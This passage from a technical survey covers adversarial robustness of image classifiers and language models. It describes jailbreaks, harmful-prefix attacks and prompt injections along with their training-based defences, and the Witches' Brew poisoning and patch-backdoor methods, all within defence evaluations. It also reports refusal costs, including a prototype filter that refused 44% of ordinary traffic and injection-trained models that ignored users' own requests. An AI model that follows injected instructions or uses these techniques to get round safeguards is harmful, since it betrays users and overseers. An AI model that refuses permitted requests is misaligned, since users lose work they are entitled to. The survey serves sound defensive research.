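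The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest run used to fit the formula took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations by the paper's rule for estimating computation. A different formula that fits the data puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, so the exact height of the plateau is uncertain.

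Tests with people give independent evidence that accuracy under attack has some ceiling below 100%, because some attacked images no longer look like the labelled object. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked versions. The three people got about 64% of them right, 25 points fewer than for the same images before the attack. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few of the four could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

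If people got all the other 7,371 attacked images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The agreement may be partly luck, since three authors are a tiny sample and nobody designed the attacks to fool them. Still, the study shows that a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the correct label at this resolution. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%. Which images are invalid also depends on the network under attack, because attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people, so a fixed list of images to exclude might not suit the next defence.

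*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect from more training data in tests of 36 existing vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in attack success, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4 points. These figures can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 results because the attacks used no gradients, had no perturbation budget, and included coloured masks, fog and artistic renderings of objects. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these simple trends don't fully separate the two effects. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used for some close competitors.

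### Computation

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than $10^{21}$ operations to train. By their estimation rule, the CutMix run that brought a WideResNet-28-10 to 57.50% took about $6 \times 10^{18}$. The extra 16 points required roughly 250 times as much computation. Wu and colleagues report training the ViT-L/2 at 3.18 steps per second on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At that speed, 10,000 epochs take about 43 hours.

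Generating the images adds to the computation. Fifty million images at 20 denoising steps each take a billion steps, or five times as many if filtering discards 80% of the images generated. But one group can generate the images once and others can reuse them. Wu and colleagues trained on images released by Wang and colleagues, which saves computation but requires trusting whoever made the images.

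The finished classifier runs without the generator, so it is as fast as any other network of its size. Engineers can make it faster still by training a smaller network for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

### What a generator can add

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can't add new observations of the world. Its pictures depend on the 50,000 training images, the generator's design and random numbers, and random numbers contain no information about cats or aeroplanes. Schmidt and colleagues' proof covers every training algorithm, so it also applies to training a generator and then training a classifier on its pictures. The gains from generated images on CIFAR-10 suggest that earlier methods had made poor use of the 50,000 training images.

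The generator's design is the most likely source of the improvement. A classifier that trains on the same images hundreds of times can memorise them, which leads to robust overfitting. By learning to remove noise from images, a diffusion model also learns to generate plausible new images that fall between the training images. Training on these generated images passes some of what the diffusion model has learned to the classifier.

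Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether the generator was copying its training images. They took 10,000 pictures from each source and found each picture's closest match among the training images, the test images and the other pictures from that source. For DDPM, 21.8% of the closest matches were training images and 20.2% were test images. If DDPM had been copying, its pictures would have matched training images far more often than test images, as CutMix's did (84.0% against 4.5%). Variety also mattered, as pictures from BigGAN, an older generator, mostly resembled one another and added only 1.55 points of robust accuracy, compared with 6.29 for DDPM.

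It is less clear how realistic the images must be. Bartoldson and colleagues got better results with better images, but they produced much of the range in quality by having EDM remove the noise in fewer, coarser steps, as few as five instead of 20. Their results are strong evidence that a large drop in quality matters, but weaker evidence about small differences between good generators. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic data drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution can improve robustness. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suspect that image quality may not be the main factor, and point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

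Their own method is a more direct test of whether a diffusion model has learned something that a classifier hasn't. They feed the diffusion model a slightly noisy version of each training image and record the activity in its middle layers. While the classifier trains on the attacked version of the image, an extra loss term pushes its internal activity to be similar to the recorded activity. The classifier does not need the diffusion model after training.

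With 20 million generated images, this raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86% and its clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%. Robust accuracy rose more, from 55.27% to 57.71%, in a WideResNet-34-10 trained without generated images. The smaller gain with generated images may mean that they already provide some of the same knowledge, though the two networks differ.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them. With 1 million generated images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, lower than without the extra loss term. So neither the architecture nor the noise explains the benefit, and learning to generate images seems essential.

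Generated images can improve robustness much more if the generator has learned from real images beyond the classifier's training set. Wang and colleagues showed this on TinyImageNet, which contains a subset of ImageNet's classes. Without generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 had 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding one million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while adding the same number from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, about five times the gain. The share of original images in each batch also differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

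### When generated data can fail

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) analyses classifiers trained only on generated data. If the generator can produce every kind of real input, and none of them too rarely, error on real data falls at the same rate as it would with real training data, up to a constant factor. If the generator misses some real inputs entirely, no such guarantee is possible, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on generated inputs and wrong on almost every input the generator misses. This can happen even if generated images are extremely close to real ones on average.

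Correct answers on generated images can guarantee a limit on a classifier's error on real images if neither the classifier's output nor the true class probabilities can change abruptly. Suppose the classifier's score for a generated image is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, so its answer stays the same for every real image within a distance of 0.5. If the classifier is right about the generated image and the correct answer is equally stable, it is also right about all those real images. Its error on real data exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the share of real images that lie outside the stable neighbourhood of every correctly classified generated image.

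Adversarial training encourages this kind of stability, which might help explain why generated images work so well with it. This is only a conjecture, because Odunlami and colleagues studied ordinary error rather than robust accuracy, and adversarial training enforces stability only for small perturbations of each image.

Their experiments suggest that current generators miss most real images in the strict mathematical sense. They recreated photographs from eight ImageNet classes with four recent image generators, and a neural network could tell the real and generated pictures apart almost perfectly. They also trained classifiers on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. One had an error of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real images. Normal training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. Among 90 ordinary network designs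 trained only on generated images, those with lower error on generated test images generally had lower error on real ones too.

Generated images can be useful for training even when they are easy to tell from real ones. If every generated picture had one corner pixel in a colour never found there in real pictures, a detector could separate the two sets perfectly, but a classifier could still learn what a bear looks like. Results on CIFAR-10 support this. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer on different mixtures of original and generated images, then tested it on real images under 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with only original images, 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with only generated images. The original images hardly mattered for training once the generated ones were available. Testing on real images remains essential, however, because a test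 set of generated images could not have revealed the failures that Odunlami and colleagues constructed.

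## Augmented training data for language models

Developers also augment the training data for language models and the filters used with them. In published tests, this often reduces the success rate of attacks by 50% to more than 90%, a larger effect than ordinary augmentation has on image classifiers. It reduces success most consistently for attacks that resemble the added examples. No standard test measures how well these defences work against the strongest attacks.

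Attack success rates in this section are for unpoisoned models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

### What changes with text

Small changes to pixel values rarely alter what a picture shows, but deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Rapid Response* when they used a language model to write new versions of known jailbreaks. One version, meant to ask for bomb-making instructions, instead asked how to build a device that warns a community of emergencies. A filter trained to block that prompt would learn to block a harmless question.

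In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) checked for such changes by giving the original and altered versions of each test prompt to a model without safety training. They discarded the altered prompt if the two answers had too little in common.

Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, because one new word can make a harmless request dangerous, while a translation into French changes nearly every word and keeps the meaning. Attackers can also rewrite the whole prompt, as long as the answer is still useful to them. Researchers therefore test a collection of attacks, and the results depend heavily on which attacks they include.

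All the methods below rely at least partly on text that a language model wrote. That text can contain poisoned examples or pass on the model's traits.

### Safety-recovery examples

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in response to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. In the base model, which has had no safety training, starting responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%.

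To see why this is a weakness, split the probability of a harmful response $h$ to a request $x$ after the first $k$ tokens:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_{\le k} \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

If a model starts a harmful response with probability 0.001 and would then continue it with probability 0.9, it produces the full response with probability 0.0009 and looks safe. An attacker who can supply the opening raises that probability to 0.9.

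A safety-recovery example contains a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful response, and then a refusal. Training on such examples makes a model less likely to continue a harmful response once it has begun. Ordinary safety data rarely contain such text, because people don't naturally write responses that switch to a refusal mid-sentence.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with these responses. They set $k$ to zero half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and to a random number from 1 to 100 otherwise. Each batch combined 16 safety examples with 64 harmless instructions, which were paired with the original model's answers so that the model would keep answering them as before. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

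| Attack | Test requests | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

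The tests with harmful openings used new requests but closely resembled the training examples. For the other attacks, which did not closely resemble them, the reduction ranged from about half to almost 99%. Any additional refusal training might have produced some of the improvement, since the original model had none of the extra training and half of the added safety examples were ordinary refusals.

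Qi and colleagues measured the training's effect on general performance by comparing the model's responses to general instructions with those of an older model. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. A win rate doesn't directly show how often a model refuses harmless requests, especially those that merely sound dangerous. Attackers could still remove the safety behaviour by fine-tuning the model on harmful data, although these attacks were less effective in several cases.

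Ordering the training data can also make safety training affect later tokens, without using recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordered data with standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour safe responses over unsafe ones. Across three models, ordered data raised the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, and the models resisted harmful openings better. The suppression measurements used unsafe responses similar to those in training.

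### Many variants from one observed attack

Peng and colleagues assumed that some jailbreaks would succeed, and tried to block similar ones quickly. They took one successful example of each of six published jailbreak strategies. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, summarised the strategy in each example and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. They used these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts to fine-tune Llama-Guard-2-8B, a model that checks prompts before the main model answers them.

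Tests of the retrained filter used GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the main model. Compared with the original filter, it reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% on new examples of the same attacks and by 93.6% on modified versions. If attacks had succeeded 25% of the time against the original filter, these reductions would lower the success rate to 0.1% for new examples and 1.6% for modified versions.

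The modified versions still belonged to the six strategies. For instance, if the filter had trained on requests in one kind of code, it was tested on requests in another. The 93.6% figure therefore shows that the filter can handle some changes to a known strategy, but not whether it can handle a new one.

To test how much the variants themselves contribute, Peng and colleagues ran a separate experiment that replaced them with repeated copies of the six observed examples, keeping the training set the same size. Attack success averaged 12% with the repeated examples and about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

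The variants helped other types of filter less. In one method, a language model wrote text-matching rules for the observed attacks and their variants. These rules worked well on new examples of the same attacks, but they lost much more effectiveness than the retrained filter did on modified versions.

Peng and colleagues report that retraining the filter only minimally increased refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts. After training, they adjusted the filter's threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which they acknowledge may partly explain the low refusal rate. Refusals could rise more among users who write different kinds of prompts.

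The approach requires someone to notice a successful attack soon after it happens. It suits misuse that takes many conversations better than cases where a single response could cause serious harm.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic text

Companies often fine-tune a model on attacks that have worked against it. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that the resulting improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to code. They instead trained separate classifiers to check the user's prompts and the model's responses.

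The classifiers follow a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not. Sharma and colleagues produced the training data and classifiers as follows:

1. Generate. A model without safety training writes harmful and harmless requests that cover the list, along with responses.
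2. Augment. The program translates and paraphrases this text, changes the surrounding instructions and applies known jailbreak techniques, often several at once.
3. Add attacks. A language model writes further jailbreaks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. Train. The classifiers learn from all of this text plus a large pool of harmless examples. The response classifier updates its score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful response partway through.

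About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to break a prototype. None found a jailbreak that made it answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which makes it impractical, so the result is weaker evidence for a usable system.

A later version had more categories of harmless content, more augmentation and new thresholds. When it guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, it blocked over 95% of test jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

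The test included 5,681 jailbreaks built with techniques and text transformations that were absent from the training augmentation. These are better evidence about unseen attacks than new variants of a known strategy. This is less clear for the response classifier, because it doesn't receive the prompt, and an unfamiliar prompt can still produce a familiar-looking harmful response. The classifier performed better on the new attacks than on familiar ones, possibly because some of them produced strange responses that were easier to detect.

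Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of transformations in the training data. Classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. This is more direct evidence that augmentation helps than the comparison with an unguarded model, which tests the whole system at once.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained their classifiers on similar synthetic data but changed how the classifiers work. Their final system first checks the main model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier that reads the prompt and response together. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers attacked it for about 1,700 hours without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight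 target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

The new design probably accounts for little of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Different thresholds, underlying models or lists of restricted content could explain most of the drop. Cunningham and colleagues also didn't vary the augmentation, so the result shows that classifiers trained on augmented data can be practical, but not how much the augmentation contributes.

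### Simulated prompt injections

In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker puts an instruction in material the model has to read, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow that instruction instead of the user's. *StruQ* (2024) addresses this by marking the trusted prompt and the untrusted data as separate parts of the input and training the model to follow instructions only in the prompt.

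*SecAlign* (2024) trains on pairs of responses. Suppose the user asks for a recipe and the data consist of the word "Omelette". The training program adds a simulated injection to the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The desirable response $y_w$ is the recipe, and the undesirable response $y_l$ is about yoga. The model then learns from both through direct preference optimisation:

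$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The term $r(y)$ measures how much more likely the training has made response $y$. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely, relative to the starting model.

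*StruQ* reports strong protection against injections written by people but only some protection against those optimised by an algorithm. In *SecAlign*'s tests, optimised injections succeeded against undefended models 89% and 97% of the time, and they succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign models as against StruQ models. Both papers report little loss of usefulness, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that both methods made Llama-3-8B somewhat less useful. In some of its tests, more than 90% of injections succeeded against the StruQ model.

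A model trained to ignore injected instructions may also ignore the user's own, which is the equivalent of refusing a harmless request. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign training can cause this problem. SecAlign always put the simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. When a model uses tools such as a file reader, the last instruction is often the user's request. In one example, the model gave an empty response to it.

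Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data. They also used the model's own responses as training targets instead of an older model's. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as percentages. AgentDojo tests tool use, and SEP is another injection benchmark.

| Training targets | Position of injections | AgentDojo tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo attack success | SEP attack success |
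|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 59.8 | 14.7 | 99.7 |
| The model's own responses | End | 15.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| The model's own responses | Varied | 84.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| An older model's responses | Varied | 15.5 | 0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5's responses | Varied | 57.7 | 7.7 | 36.2 |

The two zeros for attack success are less impressive than they look, because a model that completes few tasks for the user will probably carry out few for an attacker. Varying the position of the injections restored the model's usefulness with almost no loss of security. Similarly, Cutout worked better in adversarial training when the blank square moved around. The best version also completed far more tasks than the undefended model, for reasons that are less clear. Resistance to injections can't explain the gain on tasks without an attack, so the fine-tuning must also have changed how the model handles tools.

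The training data contained only general instructions, with no examples of tool use or web browsing, but the protection carried over to both. A later revision of the paper also reports a better balance of security and usefulness for Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model.

### Unseen attacks in text and images

Image classifiers trained on varied pictures improved most on corruptions similar to those pictures, but more than half of the gain carried over to dissimilar ones. Results for text are roughly comparable. Training on safety-recovery examples reduced the success of harmful openings by more than 90% in every test, but the reduction for other attacks depended heavily on the attack and the test set. Constitutional Classifiers blocked many jailbreaks that used unfamiliar techniques, and SecAlign resisted optimised injections after training only on simple ones. The evidence for Rapid Response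 covers only new versions of known strategies.

Ordinary augmentation gives image classifiers almost no protection against PGD attacks, so adversarial training computes new attacks against the network at every step. The text methods mostly use attacks prepared in advance, yet they often help a great deal.

One possible reason is that they fill obvious gaps in the training data, such as the lack of refusals that begin partway through a response. Injection defences also have an advantage that image classifiers lack, because the input format identifies the text the model should distrust. *SecAlign* suggests that language models may therefore be easier to secure against injections than classifiers are against adversarial examples.

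Weaker testing could be another reason. A label-smoothed image classifier seemed robust until researchers used better attacks at the same perturbation budget. Text has no comparable standard test that could expose such a failure. Skilled attackers have still broken defences of this kind in adaptive evaluations, including an intermediate version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, although that took substantial effort.

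## Augmentation as a defence against poisoned data

Augmentation can protect better against poisoned training data than against adversarial examples, because it alters the attacker's images before the model learns from them. CutMix makes simple backdoors much less reliable, and mixup halves the success rate of a strong clean-label attack. But much of this protection disappears when the attacker prepares for the augmentation, and the setting that gave the best protection in adaptive tests lowered clean accuracy by six points.

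Flips and crops alone don't stop a simple backdoor. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put a four-pixel pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as the attacker's class. A ResNet-50 trained with random crops and flips assigned 92.93% of test images with the pattern to that class. With seven different backdoors in the same dataset, the pattern still worked 91.58% of the time.

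### Patch backdoors and CutMix

An attacker can also plant a patch backdoor without changing any labels. Suppose the attacker stamps the same small patch on training images of trucks. The patch is more consistent than the trucks' appearance, so the network can easily lower its loss by associating the patch with the label "truck". At test time, the attacker stamps the patch on a picture of a deer, and the network classifies it as a truck.

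Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested this attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They stamped 4 by 4 patches on either every image of the target class or a tenth of them (500 images, or 1% of the training set). They averaged their results over only four runs. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the test with 20 runs. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

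| Training | All patched, 2020 | All patched, 2021 | 10% patched, 2020 | 10% patched, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100 | 98.3 | 57 | 45.6 |
| Mixup | 100 | 99.8 | 42 | 23.9 |
| CutMix | 36 | 14.1 | 23 | 7.0 |

CutMix helps in every column, while mixup does nothing when every target-class image has the patch. The obvious explanation is that CutMix covers the patch, but it rarely does. Take a 4 by 4 trigger in the top left corner of a 32 by 32 image, and a 16 by 16 CutMix box whose centre is equally likely to fall on any pixel. The box covers the trigger's full width only if its centre lies in one of the first nine columns, and its full height only if the centre lies in one of the first nine rows. The chance of covering the whole trigger is therefore

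$$\left(\frac{9}{32}\right)^2 \approx 8\%$$

and the chance of touching it at all is about 14%. Borgnia and colleagues varied the size of the box, which raises the average chance of full coverage to about one in eight. They also placed the patch at a random position in each image, and a 16 by 16 box covers a patch near the middle about 17% of the time.

Random crops damage a corner trigger more than CutMix does. With a four-pixel border, they cut off part of a trigger that touches the corner 69% of the time, yet the corner pattern in Alex and colleagues' experiment almost always worked. Occlusion alone is therefore a weak explanation for CutMix's success.

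The labels better explain why CutMix works as a defence. Suppose every truck image has the patch, and CutMix pastes a 16 by 16 region from a truck image into a deer image. The region usually contains no part of the patch, but the label is still 0.25 truck. To predict that label, the network has to recognise trucks by something other than the patch. Borgnia and colleagues give a similar explanation.

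Mixup keeps the strength of the patch in proportion to the truck's share of the label, so the network can keep relying on the patch. If mixup blends a patched truck with a deer at $\lambda = 0.7$, the patch remains at 70% of its contrast and the label is 0.7 truck. When only a tenth of the trucks have the patch, the network has to learn what the unpatched trucks look like anyway, which may be why mixup helps in that case.

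The 2021 paper also tested mixing against other published attacks:

| Attack | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65 | 25 | 15 |
| Poison Frogs | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Convex Polytope | 95 | 70 | 50 |

Poison Frogs and Convex Polytope are attacks meant to make a model misclassify one chosen test image. Poison Frogs gives training images internal features close to those of the chosen image, while Convex Polytope surrounds that image's features with those of the poisoned images, an arrangement that is harder to disturb. The attackers didn't design their poison to survive mixing, so the results show only how the defence performs against attackers who don't expect it.

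### How Witches' Brew works

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stronger attack of this kind. The attacker picks a test image, such as a particular photograph of an otter, and a wrong label, such as "labrador". The attacker then makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures of labradors, so that training on them has a similar effect to training on the otter photograph with the label "labrador". Adding the mislabelled photograph itself would be easiest, but a reviewer could notice it.

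Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the network would compute from the otter labelled "labrador", and let $g_p$ be the sum of the gradients from the altered labradors. The attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. To see why this works, consider one small training step of size $a$ on the altered labradors. The loss on the mislabelled otter changes by about

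$$-a\, g_t \cdot g_p$$

If the gradients are aligned, this is negative, so the network becomes more likely to call the otter a labrador even though the otter is not in the training set. The attack takes these steps:

1. Take a network trained on clean data and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Choose some training images with the label "labrador" and add a small random perturbation to each.
3. Adjust the perturbations for 250 steps to align the gradients, keeping every pixel value within the budget.
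4. Repeat from eight random starting points and keep the set with the best alignment.

The victim then trains a new network from scratch with different starting parameters, so the gradients may not stay aligned. In practice, they stayed aligned enough for the attack to work. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment between the attacker's gradient and the training gradient in each epoch. It remained positive on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

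The attack needs few images and no trigger at test time. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training images by at most 8/255 made a ResNet-18 misclassify the chosen image 80% of the time. Preparing the poisoned ImageNet took less than four hours on a GPU. The attack hardly affects clean accuracy.

Geiping and colleagues also ran an early test of augmentation as a defence. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255 and trained eight networks for each of ten chosen test images. Without augmentation, the attack succeeded every time. When the victim used random flips and crops, success fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when the attackers applied random flips, shifts and crops while optimising the perturbations, so augmentation gave little protection against an attacker who prepared for it.

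### Mixing against Witches' Brew

Borgnia and colleagues started from this stronger version of the attack, so their baseline network already used flips and crops. They expected mixing to help because the attack works only if the network learns an irregular decision boundary around one image. Mixup trains the network to change its prediction gradually between images, which makes it harder to create a small isolated region with the wrong label.

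They also tested MaxUp, from Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*. MaxUp makes several augmented copies of each training image and trains on whichever copy has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{j \le m}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(T_j(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

If four Cutout copies of one image have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4, MaxUp trains on the last one. This resembles adversarial training, except that MaxUp picks the worst of a few random changes instead of using the gradient to search for a worse one. Gong and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise as the augmentation, MaxUp acts like a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which makes the loss smoother around each image.

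In the adaptive test, Borgnia and colleagues used the victim's augmentation to train the clean network on which the attacker computes the perturbations. These are the results on CIFAR-10, as percentages:

| Training | Basic attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90 | 90 | 92.08 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.64 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 |
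| Mixup | 45 | 72 | 91.50 |
| Mixup of four images | 5 | 55 | 87.45 |
| MaxUp with four Cutout copies | 5 | 20 | 86.05 |

Mixup halves the success rate of the basic attack, but the adaptive attack makes up more than half of that reduction. Mixing four images almost stops the basic attack, but the adaptive attack still succeeds 55% of the time. Only MaxUp keeps the adaptive attack's success rate well below 50%.

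These rates are imprecise because they come from few runs. Borgnia and colleagues report 20 runs per setting, each with a different test image and wrong label. Mixup's 45% corresponds to nine successes in 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 68%. Some of the rates may come from even fewer runs. The 2021 paper reports mixup's adaptive result as 72.73%, which matches eight successes in 11 runs but is impossible with 20 equally weighted runs.

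Against CutMix, the basic attack succeeded 75% of the time and the adaptive attack 60%. This gap is a clear sign of noise, because an attacker who knows about CutMix can still choose the basic attack, so knowing about the defence can't reduce the best available success rate. The 75% rate also means that CutMix has no demonstrated advantage over mixup, although Borgnia and colleagues interpret the 60% as evidence that CutMix resists adaptive attacks better because the attacker can't predict where the box will fall.

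The adaptive attack may not be the strongest one either. Geiping and colleagues recovered most of their attack's success by applying flips and crops while optimising the poisoned images. In the 2020 mixing experiments, the only adaptation described was training the attacker's network with mixing. An attacker who also blended the poisoned images with others while optimising them might do better, so even MaxUp's 20% is not a safe upper limit.

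Borgnia and colleagues found a similar benefit on ImageNet when the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Across ten trials, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 50% with ordinary mixup and to 30% with mixtures of four images.

### The claim of no accuracy trade-off

The title of the 2020 paper includes the claim that strong augmentation works "without an accuracy tradeoff". One supporting result is a rise in clean accuracy from 85% to 94% when CutMix is used against the patch backdoor. But the 85% comes from a network that the poison had already damaged. Every training image of one class carried the patch, so the network learned to depend on it and often failed on clean test images of that class. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so failing on nearly all of one class would lower accuracy by about nine points.

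An attack that does this much damage is also easy to notice. In the more realistic case, with a tenth of the class patched, CutMix still raised clean accuracy, though only from 94% to 95%, so the claim holds for CutMix against simple patches.

The stronger defences against Witches' Brew reduced clean accuracy more than the weaker ones. Mixup, CutMix and Cutout each reduced it by less than a percentage point, but the attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time in the adaptive tests. Mixing four images reduced clean accuracy by 4.63 points, and MaxUp with Cutout reduced it by 6.03. MaxUp still did better than the noisiest DP-SGD setting tested, which had 81.62% clean accuracy and a 40% adaptive success rate. That baseline limited the gradient of each batch instead of each example, so it was not full DP-SGD.

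### DP-InstaHide and its guarantee

Experiments can't rule out a better attack, so Borgnia and colleagues looked for a proof. Their method, DP-InstaHide, replaces the random masks of InstaHide, an earlier scheme for hiding training images, with random noise. It averages $k$ images and adds noise to every pixel value:

$$z = \frac{1}{k}(x_1 + \dots + x_k) + \eta$$

The noise $\eta$ comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its scale is $\sigma$. Each image contributes only $1/k$ of the mixture, so less noise can hide its influence. The theorem assumes that any two images differ by at most 1 in total, adding up the differences over all pixel values. Generating $T$ mixtures from $n$ images is then differentially private, with $\delta = 0$ and

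$$\varepsilon = T \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{k}{n}\big(e^{1/(k\sigma)} - 1\big)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

The fraction $k/n$ is the chance that a mixture contains a particular image. (The full theorem takes the larger of two expressions, and this is the larger one for the settings below.)

Differential privacy limits poisoning because it limits the effect of each training image. By an earlier theorem that the paper uses, an attacker who alters $l$ images can reduce the probability that the attack fails by at most a factor of $e^{l\varepsilon}$. If the attack would almost certainly fail on clean data, then

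$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \;\le\; 1 - e^{-l\varepsilon}$$

The paper uses $n = T = 50{,}000$ for CIFAR-10. With mixtures of four images and a noise scale of 16/255, the exact formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 211$, while the simpler bound $T/(k\sigma)$ gives about 199,000. Even with the smaller value, the theorem guarantees only that an attack fails with a probability of at least around $10^{-91}$ for one poisoned image and $10^{-45{,}700}$ for 500. Neither guarantee rules out an attack that almost always succeeds.

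To cap the attack's success at 50%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most 0.69 for one poisoned image and 0.0014 for 500. With four-image mixtures, that requires a noise scale of about 1.6 times the full brightness range for one image and about 720 times for 500. No classifier could learn much from images this noisy.

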